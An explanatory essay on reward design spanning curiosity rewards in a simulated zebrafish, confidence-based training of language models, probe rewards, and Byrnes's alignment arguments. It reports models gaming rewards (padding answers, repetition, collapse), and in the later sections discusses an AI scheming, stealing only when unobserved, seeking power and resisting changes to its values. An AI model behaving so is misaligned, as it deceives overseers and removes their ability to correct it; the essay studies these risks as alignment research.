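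### A simulated zebrafish that stops swimming

Zebrafish larvae swim to hold their position when moving stripes make it look to them as if they are drifting backwards. If researchers fix a larva's head in place and its swimming no longer affects the stripes, it struggles, goes passive for a while, then tries again. Earlier experiments showed that certain neurons signal each failed attempt. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, add up these signals and eventually suppress swimming.

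Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, reproduced this cycle in a simulated fish with a camera and five movable joints. Its reward compares two learned models:

1. The fish first swims freely, and one model learns how swimming changes what it sees. The researchers then freeze this model.
2. They fix the fish's head, and a second model learns what happens now.
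3. The mismatch ε measures how much the two predictions differ. It is high when the fish swims, because only the old model predicts movement, and low when it rests.
4. The reward is |ε̄ − ε|, where ε̄ is a moving average of recent mismatch. A separate penalty discourages effort.

Suppose ε is 1 during swimming and 0 at rest, and the average moves a tenth of the way to the latest value at each step. After a long rest, the first step of swimming gives a reward of 0.9. By the tenth step the reward has fallen to 0.35. If the fish then stops, the reward rises to 0.59, so the fish gets more reward by alternating between swimming and resting than by doing either continuously.

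Keller and colleagues compared this reward with four established forms of curiosity:

| Basis of the reward | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | −log(probability the model gave to what happened) | Favours noise |
| Copying a fixed random network | (network's output − agent's guess)² | Favours noise, according to Keller and colleagues |
| Disagreement | Variance among several models' predictions | Fades as the models come to agree |
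| Learning progress | log(new model's probability ÷ old model's probability) | Fades as learning ends |

Fish with these rewards ended up either always swimming or always passive. Fish with the two-model reward settled into the natural cycle within 10 million simulated steps, and their swimming around each switch most resembled that of 11 real larvae.

The researchers also compared the artificial network with recordings from about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. They paired each real cell with the artificial unit whose activity was most similar. Around the switch to passivity, the match was almost as good as between two real fish, and much better than with the other rewards.

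This result is impressive, but it is less independent of the real fish than it looks, because Keller and colleagues designed the reward with the fish in mind. The mismatch corresponds to the neurons and the moving average to the astrocytes. The brain comparison also covers only short periods around one kind of event, when different fish respond almost identically. Many reward rules that make an agent give up after repeated failure might do well in this comparison.

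### Language models rewarded for confidence

Engineers often train language models on problems with known answers, rewarding each correct solution. Such answers are expensive to collect, so Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's own confidence instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from all being equal:

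self-certainty = average over the response of −(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if all four are equally likely, and about 2.1 if one has a probability of 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each. Self-certainty does not depend on whether the likely token is correct.

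For each of 7,500 maths problems, the model wrote seven solutions, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) scored as follows:

| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Competition maths | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
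| Writing code | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence thus worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in maths, and better in code, which this training did not include. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. A smaller model produced mostly repetitive nonsense at first, and its score on school maths rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent.

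Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the model, and they concluded that such a scorer prevents cheating.

Longer training has since shown that it doesn't. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4 percent to zero.

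In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. Adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 updates.

### Why confidence can rise while accuracy falls

The simplest of these rewards gives a solution 1 point if it reaches the model's most common answer to that problem, and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues show what this does to the probability p of the most common answer. If training fully optimised the reward at each round, the new probability would be

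p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far training may move the model. With k = 2 and a starting probability of 60 percent, p goes to 75, 86 and then 92 percent. If the common answer is right, accuracy on that problem rises by the same steps. If it is wrong and the model otherwise answers correctly, accuracy falls from 40 percent to 25, 14 and 8. Real training moves more slowly but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, only three changed between right and wrong, and the model simply became surer of its first preference on the other 22.

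This explains the early gains, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. It doesn't explain a fall to zero. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each problem, it would still solve every problem where that answer was right.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the fall to what problems share. All of them use the same network, so a general habit, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number, affects every answer at once. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training and takes N times as long to settle. The shared habit receives a push from all of them, so it grows at the same speed however many there are. With enough problems, it takes over before the individual answers have settled. Ding estimates the critical number as

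N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the initial size of the shared habit, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less sure. For δ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and a model that starts out 62 percent sure of each answer, the limit is about 900 problems. Doubling λ reduces it to about 220.

The theory fits a puzzling result from He and colleagues, who gave every model 600 updates but varied the number of problems. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding also trained a small network in which removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. However, the theory's forecasts of which individual networks would collapse were no better than assuming that all of them would.

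Confidence formulas can also have loopholes. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Ten tokens at 90 percent each give 0.35, while twenty give 0.12, so the model learns to write very short answers. Rewards that average certainty over the response can instead encourage repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model listing the divisors of 284 calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142, then repeatedly checked its list without including 142. Its self-certainty was higher than it had been earlier in training.

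Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing responses at ten levels of certainty, from the tokens the model was most sure of to those it was least sure of. A response gets a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses, each on at least eight levels. Accuracy on the training problems then fell by 4 percentage points between the middle and end of training, compared with 44 points under plain self-certainty. The new reward is still computed without checking whether answers are correct, so this method may only postpone the collapse.

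*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examines a milder failure, which accuracy benchmarks can miss, in models that train repeatedly on text they wrote themselves. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but they became overconfident, including about their mistakes. Choosing the training text by the model's own confidence made this worse, though only one run tested that.

These experiments mostly used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. He and colleagues found that models whose confidence better predicted whether they were correct took longer to collapse, so larger models may take longer too.

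### Rewards read from a model's internal features

Engineers can measure other things inside a model besides confidence. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false statements in long answers by Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They used internal activity that indicates whether a statement is true, which they read with probes, small detectors trained to recognise a particular concept in the network's activity.

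To train the probes, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check claims with the help of web search. The finished system works like this:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks the model to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, so a true but irrelevant reply earns little.

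The complete system reduced false statements by 58 percent. Only 10 points came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place. Another 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate after corrections were inserted as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick one. An untrained Gemma with the same detectors and inserted corrections reduced false statements by roughly 30 percent, so the reward training accounts for perhaps half of the total reduction.

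The researchers checked whether the model had simply become more cautious. It made 63.6 factual claims per answer before training and 63.4 after, but only 59.1 when corrections were inserted, so it was somewhat more cautious in that case. Scores on ten standard tests changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, on a test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9 percent of the time. But Gemini also supplied the training labels and the final count of false statements, so the researchers would miss any consistent errors it made, except where they checked its verdicts by hand.

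The probes were cheap. Computing the rewards for 300 updates cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for asking Gemini each time.

Training a model against an internal detector can make the detector less reliable. Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by taking the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of the problem but say it could still appear with more training.

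### Do these agents have an override?

A curious agent has only half of what Byrnes calls an override. Each new observation corrects its model, but it has no innate signal, like hunger or pain, to indicate that the television isn't worth watching.

The simulated zebrafish's new model also learns from every observation. Its old model never changes, so it serves as a standard, like the finch's memory of his tutor's song. Even if the fish's head were held in place for the rest of its life, the old model would still predict that swimming moves the fish forward.

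Models trained on their own confidence have no override, and they are worse off than a brain that merely defers to its predictions, because the training strengthens what they already believe. When the reward is agreement with the most common answer, a 60 percent belief grows to 75 percent. Deferring alone could keep someone afraid of a harmless ladder, but it would not make the fear grow.

The probes in *Features as Rewards* learned from an outside source, but only before the model's training began. If the model later finds a kind of false correction that a probe scores highly, the probe gets no new labels to fix its error. Byrnes's predictors, by contrast, are corrected throughout life.

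Some tasks have an easy outside check. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof, and the check stays just as reliable as the model improves. He and colleagues also tried having a model check its own answers to number puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The checks became less accurate after about 200 updates, then recovered, and the model kept improving. These checks are only partly independent, because the same model solves the puzzles and checks the answers. One model succeeded with only one of the two sets of checking instructions they tried.

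The closest thing to an override comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They first showed that a model trained on its own most common answers stopped collapsing if they left out the cases where those answers were wrong. They then supplied correct answers for only 20 percent of the problems. For a model with 8 billion parameters, average scores on six maths tests were:

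| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model's own most common answer | 36.5% |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, its own for the rest | 35.5% |
| Correct answers for a selected 20%, its own only where they seemed reliable | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every problem | 44.6% |

Random corrections did not help, because the model kept learning from its mistakes on the other problems. It even did better when it trained only on the random 20 percent of problems that were corrected. This supports the reader's suggestion to Byrnes that rare overrides might teach a predictor too little, although a brain that defers to its predictor does not strengthen its mistakes in the same way.

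The successful method uses two small learned classifiers. One estimates whether the model's answer is reliable, and the other estimates which unreliable answers would be most useful to correct. The model trains on its own answer only when that answer seems reliable, and skips problems where its answer seems neither reliable nor worth correcting. Each correct answer also trains the classifiers, much as an override trains one of Byrnes's predictors.

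However, a learned classifier controls when a correct answer is requested. If the classifier wrongly accepts one of the model's answers, nobody checks that answer. Pain, by contrast, corrects a person who touches a hot stove even if they were sure it was cold.

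## The values a brain-like AGI would form

Experiments on rewards computed from predictions mostly measure how an agent performs a set task. They do not explain how a reward could turn into a long-term goal. Byrnes illustrates this change with a half-joking example in which he eats prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, and likes it so much that two years later he drops hints about it to his family before his birthday.

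Before his first bite, he would have said the cake would be good, but his learned predictors forecast only a mild reaction. His innate circuits then reacted strongly to the taste and corrected the predictors. He was thinking roughly "I'm eating prinsesstårta" at that moment, so the predictors learned to respond to that concept. An innate rule about tastes had made him like something he could only have learned about from experience.

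This doesn't yet explain why someone would drop hints about wanting cake, since dropping a hint doesn't taste of anything. Byrnes thinks the predictors learn early in life that idle thoughts about a thing often come just before thoughts about how to get it, and that a workable plan often comes just before the thing itself. Once the cake seems good, the thoughts that could lead to it seem good too. Suppose the valence guess is 0.1 for idly thinking about cake, 0.3 for considering how to get one, 0.6 for deciding to drop a hint and 0.9 for lifting the fork. Each step towards the cake raises the valence, so the new thought persists, and each step back lowers it.

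A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though the errand is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a fantasy from a plan, so the brain must have signals that distinguish them, and the valence predictor can learn that plans turn out better. In January 2026 he rewrote this part of his account so that it no longer depends on what those signals are, which makes it harder to fault but leaves open how the brain recognises a workable plan.

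Innate circuits can also interfere with a plan. If Byrnes feels sick while phoning a bakery to order a cake for next week, thinking about the cake triggers a weak forecast of eating, and the innate circuits respond with negative valence. He may still order it if he thinks of himself as someone who makes sensible decisions, because that thought can have positive valence even when the thought of cake does not.

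### Preferences about thoughts

Byrnes concludes that people have preferences over their thoughts, and that a brain-like AGI would too. Someone may enjoy a pattern of sounds the first time they hear it, but they cannot want or plan to hear it until they have a concept of it. The same trip can also be more or less appealing depending on whether a person thinks of it as "going to the gym" or "going to the gym to get strong".

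The thought "I'll go to the store and then I'll have milk" includes an action and an outcome, and either can make the thought attractive. A brain-like AGI could therefore value certain actions, rules or an image of itself, as well as outcomes.

A brain-like AGI's preferences might not form a consistent ranking. Byrnes imagines a choice between five lovely plates, the same five plates plus ten ugly ones, and five ordinary plates. People might choose the mixed set over the five lovely plates because spare plates are useful. They might choose the ordinary plates over the mixed set because their average quality is higher, yet prefer the lovely plates to the ordinary ones. No fixed score for each set could produce this cycle, but it can arise because each comparison draws attention to something different. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has tested these exact choices.

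Preferences about actions could make an AI safer. An agent that cares only about the final state of the world has a reason to remove anyone who stands in its way. *Reward function design* describes an AI that scores each plan on both how many paperclips it will produce and how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". This idea applies to the whole course of the plan, whereas an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take control now and return it much later.

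Suppose a plan that removes human control scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, while a more modest plan scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for control. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 and 0.8, so the AI chooses the modest plan. This works only if the paperclip score has an upper limit. Otherwise, enough paperclips could outweigh any loss of control. The AI would also need a concept of control that applies to plans unlike any it has seen.

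Byrnes also used to claim that brains have no built-in distinction between ends and means. As an example, he said that he first took out his phone only to check Twitter, but later reached for it without knowing why, because the action itself had gained a positive valence. In January 2026 he deleted the passage, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. He had already relied on a difference between ends and means in a 2025 discussion. A runner may avoid stubbing a toe because an injury would spoil a marathon or because it hurts, but only the pain is innately bad.

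Still, the valence guess is a single number, which doesn't show why a thought seems good. Byrnes suggests giving an AGI a separate value prediction for each innate drive, so that people could see which drive makes a plan attractive without having to understand the plan. They could also change the AGI's priorities at once by changing the weights:

| Plan | Curiosity | Helpfulness | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 |
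|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a puzzle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Finish a user's task | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The new weights reverse the choice without any new learning. This works only if the predictions are accurate for plans the AGI has never tried. Byrnes also warns that the AGI may not want people to change its weights.

### Rewards based only on behaviour

In 2025 Byrnes argued that a behaviourist reward would lead a brain-like AGI to scheme, meaning that it would pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do things its developers would never allow. His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) introduces the problem by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same, because the penalty can apply only to lies that someone detects, even though only the first sounds sensible.

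Suppose an AI sometimes steals. Its reward is −5 when someone notices, which happens nine times in ten, and +1 when nobody does. If the AI can't tell these cases apart, it learns an average value of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 and stops stealing. With the same rewards, a more capable AI that can tell them apart learns a value of −5 for theft that people notice and +1 for theft that they don't, so it learns to steal only when it expects not to be caught. Better detection makes unnoticed theft rarer, but its value is still +1.

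Developers can set up fake opportunities to misbehave and penalise an AI that takes them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the AI wants. Someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose scones more carefully but still likes good ones. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to be free. The prisoner is an imperfect comparison because he wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas developers shape an AI's desires from the start.

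Another hope is that training will favour the simpler rule, "don't steal", over one with an exception for unnoticed theft. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learners already handle such exceptions. For example, the game-playing program MuZero can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are bad to touch except when they are blue. Simplicity might decide between two rules that earn equal reward, but here the rule with the exception earns more.

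Byrnes also expects the AI to want to gain money, computing power and influence by any means it could get away with, because these help with almost any goal. He admits that reinforcement learning does not always find the most rewarding strategy, so this conclusion is less certain than the argument about detection.

Today's chatbots do not seem to want anything like this, although developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Byrnes gives two main reasons. First, chatbots get most of their abilities from learning to predict human text rather than from training on ratings, and developers limit how far the ratings can change them. Second, training on ratings rewards only short-term steps, which limits long-term power-seeking but may not eliminate it. He is less reassured by training on problems with checkable answers, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

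### Short rewards and imperfect overseers

One reader objected that each reward depends on what an AI did over some limited period, so training would favour seeking power only if doing so increased reward within that period. These periods are currently short. Byrnes replied that people plan much further ahead than the length of time over which they have experienced reward. For example, his ten-year-old son has a career plan for the next 30 years. In a brain-like AGI, the valence guess would likewise depend on whatever consequences a plan includes, however distant.

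This reply is weaker against a method that rewards only short steps and has a far-sighted overseer approve each one. Byrnes rejects the method mainly because he expects it to make AI less capable. He also worries that long-term desires could appear by accident, but he agrees with the reader that this shows only that the method might fail. Another reader expects the rewarded steps to lengthen to a year or even ten years as companies train AI for longer tasks.

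Byrnes had also argued that using AI assistants to help people supervise would not solve the problem, because the assistants would miss some misbehaviour. The first reader replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the AI in training cannot systematically exploit their mistakes, and accused Byrnes of treating that AI as flawless and its supervisors as flawed.

Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the AI would want if it were sure of success, not whether it would ever succeed. A child who loves climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, but that wish doesn't make the child a security risk. This reply defends the claim by narrowing it. If an AI would misbehave when certain of success but is never certain, it could cooperate for as long as people use it.

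Byrnes had added that the assistants would scheme too. The reader suggested starting with a trustworthy human and using each trustworthy assistant to help supervise the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to the passage and revised it, though he doubts the approach for other reasons.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes asks why people don't learn to behave as badly as his argument predicts for AI. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of deals that would harm aliens he will never meet. On the first day, he accepts a deal that spares 100,000 people from HIV but puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye. By the tenth day, the deal would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses even though nobody would ever find out.

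Byrnes's explanation is that the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself, as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. If the reward function in the theft example also gave −3 for the thought "I'm taking something from someone who needs it", unnoticed theft would be worth 1 − 3 = −2, and the AI would have a reason not to steal even when nobody could see.

This works only if the thought stays unpleasant. In Byrnes's account of sympathy, the predictor that recognises people learns only when someone is present, and otherwise responds without learning. Harming an absent friend therefore does not teach people that doing so has no consequences for them. He thinks this pause in learning only partly explains why such rewards work. He counts compassion, norm-following, morality and self-image among the human drives that depend on thoughts.

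A reader objected that the argument about getting caught also applies to any imperfect reward based on thoughts, because the AI could learn to satisfy whatever detects sincerity instead of being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed. People do something similar when they avoid the pain of sympathy by looking away from a suffering friend. Byrnes also points out that curiosity depends on what an agent knows but makes the problem worse. He considers rewards based on thoughts necessary but not sufficient for a safe brain-like AGI, and says he has not yet worked out exactly how they avoid his argument.

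The evidence from people is also mixed. Another reader guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep accepting the deals, and attributed much good behaviour to people's dependence on each other and the risk of punishment. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that a reward function can produce kindness.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), also by Byrnes, examines the risk of punishment in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than people might be unable to imagine being caught, and then nothing would keep it from lying. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by manipulating it.

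The pessimist answers that people often go astray when they have no social contact or when nobody can check their power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for 30 years but, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and he still lived among people whose opinions could matter to him. An AI that no human could check would be in a much more extreme position than he was.

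Byrnes wants to copy only some human drives, leaving out those that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. He expects an AI with only sympathy reward to maximise pleasure ruthlessly, even if people wanted to live differently. He hopes approval reward would restrain it by making it take pride in honesty and helpfulness.

### Correcting desires too little or too much

Pausing the predictor when nobody is present is one case of a more general choice about how much an AGI's desires should keep changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning about the world, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning what to want, such as gaining a desire for a new activity by enjoying it. An AGI must keep learning about the world to be useful, but developers could slow or stop changes to its desires.

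If developers let an AGI's desires keep changing, those desires will match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. If the reward depends on positive feedback from people, for instance, the AGI may come to want to force people to give it. If developers stop the changes too early, the AGI keeps whatever desires it learned first. Byrnes notes that once one concept predicts reward well, the AGI has little prediction error left from which to learn to value other concepts that predict reward equally well. Two AGIs with the same reward function and the same experiences could therefore end up with different values if the experiences came in a different order.

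An AGI could also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. This would protect its good desires, but also any bad ones that should be corrected.

Developers might instead find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI, give it a very high valence, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it, because such concepts are vague and their associations change as an agent learns. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some ideas of helpfulness and conflicts with others, and new technology could create much stranger cases.

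When people consider such a case, they think about it from several angles and notice how it makes them feel. Byrnes suspects this makes "human flourishing" seem clearer than it is, because people consult their own innate rewards whenever they use the term. An AGI without similar rewards would have only the associations it had learned. Byrnes expects the resulting mistakes to be blatant, but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument".

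Machine-learning engineers often stop training after a model has learned the main pattern in its data but before it starts fitting the noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work for desires. When people notice that an AI has misled them, they get annoyed and respond badly, so the AI would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

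A reader pointed out that "too little" and "too much" suggest a happy medium, but an AI could have both problems at once. It might exploit errors in rewards it often receives while keeping accidental desires about situations it has rarely encountered.

*Reward function design*, which Byrnes published in December 2025 as a starter pack for other researchers, puts these two risks alongside four other ways of thinking about rewards:

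- whether a reward depends on thoughts or only on behaviour
- whether a failure comes from the reward function or from learned values that differ from it
- whether an agent's desires concern future outcomes or how it acts now
- whether a reward spreads from its original trigger to similar thoughts

Byrnes has no single theory that unites the five ideas, but he describes some links between them. If a reward for doing something spreads to the idea of doing it, the agent gets a reward for thinking about it. Pride may arise this way, and it lets a person feel good now about being honest, whatever happens later. The distinction between a faulty reward function and faulty learned values is less useful when thoughts are rewarded, because it assumes that developers are rewarding behaviour.

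In a discussion of the starter pack, a reader suggested a computer search for good reward functions, like the one Singh and colleagues ran in their grid world. Byrnes answered that a search cannot help if every function in its range produces a dangerous AI. He would use trial and error to adjust the strength of different drives, but only after theory had identified a range with some good options. Even then, an AI that seemed compassionate in tests with other AIs might be indifferent to people.

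Another proposal in the same discussion does not rely on thoughts at all. It would pay an AI during training in a way that makes it averse to risk, with a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. With α = 1, a certain payment of 1 has a utility of 0.63, and no fortune, however large, has a utility above 1. The AI would therefore turn down any gamble with less than a 63 percent chance of success if it had to give up the certain payment to take it. Cooperating for modest pay could then be more attractive than trying to seize power, whatever the AI wanted to spend its resources on. But the AI has to acquire this attitude to risk in training and keep it in situations with far higher stakes. Byrnes objected to an earlier suggestion in the discussion that describing the motivation we want is easier than writing code that produces it.

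### How much depends on innate reward

Byrnes considers the reward function the most important thing that developers of a brain-like AGI can control. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two signs, it learns to be extremely good at losing. A tiny change in reward can therefore reverse what an agent learns, but a board game leaves little room for other influences, such as the parents, friends, books and laws that a person grows up with.

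A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate social drives. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise everyone's welfare, arose through explicit reasoning, and some people now feel its demands strongly because they have thought about them so much. The reader added that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, and said they would rather have the morality of Anthropic's Claude Opus rule the world than that of a randomly chosen person.

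Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He agreed that moral movements go beyond innate drives, but thought they build on feelings such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice. Nobody has started a movement about whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves, which is a good reason to think that innate reward limits which values can spread. But innate reward does not explain why one society accepts slavery and another abolishes it, since people in both have much the same innate drives.

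Another reader compared choosing a reward function to editing a baby's genes in the hope of producing the next Nelson Mandela, and suggested that people should teach an AI the way they raise children. Byrnes answered that identical twins have similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country. He conceded that an identical twin of Mandela who grew up among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

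The twin evidence supports Byrnes less than it seems to, because twins' shared genes affect more than innate reward, and growing up in the same country gives them much of the same culture. Byrnes accepts that developers have to design the reward function and the training environment together, but thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. Someone who believes that values come mainly from learning data can agree and still expect the environment to determine which of many possible outcomes occurs once the reward function is adequate.

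In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the researcher Adam Marblestone, like Byrnes, expects some of the most relevant ideas for making AI safe to come from studying how the brain's innate circuits train its learning areas. Even if culture supplies most human values, this research could help by showing what makes a child receptive to them. Byrnes thinks testing his hypotheses about social drives still requires much more experimental data, including detailed wiring maps.

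### Which conclusions depend on a brain-like AI

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that the language models of the time were not AGI, partly because they could not found and run companies as people can. Language models have become much more capable since then.

The argument about getting caught is not limited to brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks it would apply equally to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning instead of from predicting human text. He said in 2025 that this was not yet the case, but he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence. Whatever the AI's design, the argument applies only if the AI can tell when people will notice what it does.

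Separate value predictions for different drives would work in any reinforcement learner that can keep several at once. The plan to stop changing an AGI's desires while it keeps learning about the world depends more on brain-like design, because it assumes the AGI stores beliefs and desires separately. A language model trained only to predict text has no clear line between expecting a word and wanting to write it.

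People and language models also imitate in different ways. A person who sees or hears someone do something has to want to do the same before copying it. A language model trained on human text produces similar text without needing to want to. Byrnes thinks this automatic imitation is the main reason that current language models behave as well as they do, and he expects a brain-like AGI to lack it. Examples of kind behavior in its training data would then teach it what kindness looks like without making it want to be kind.
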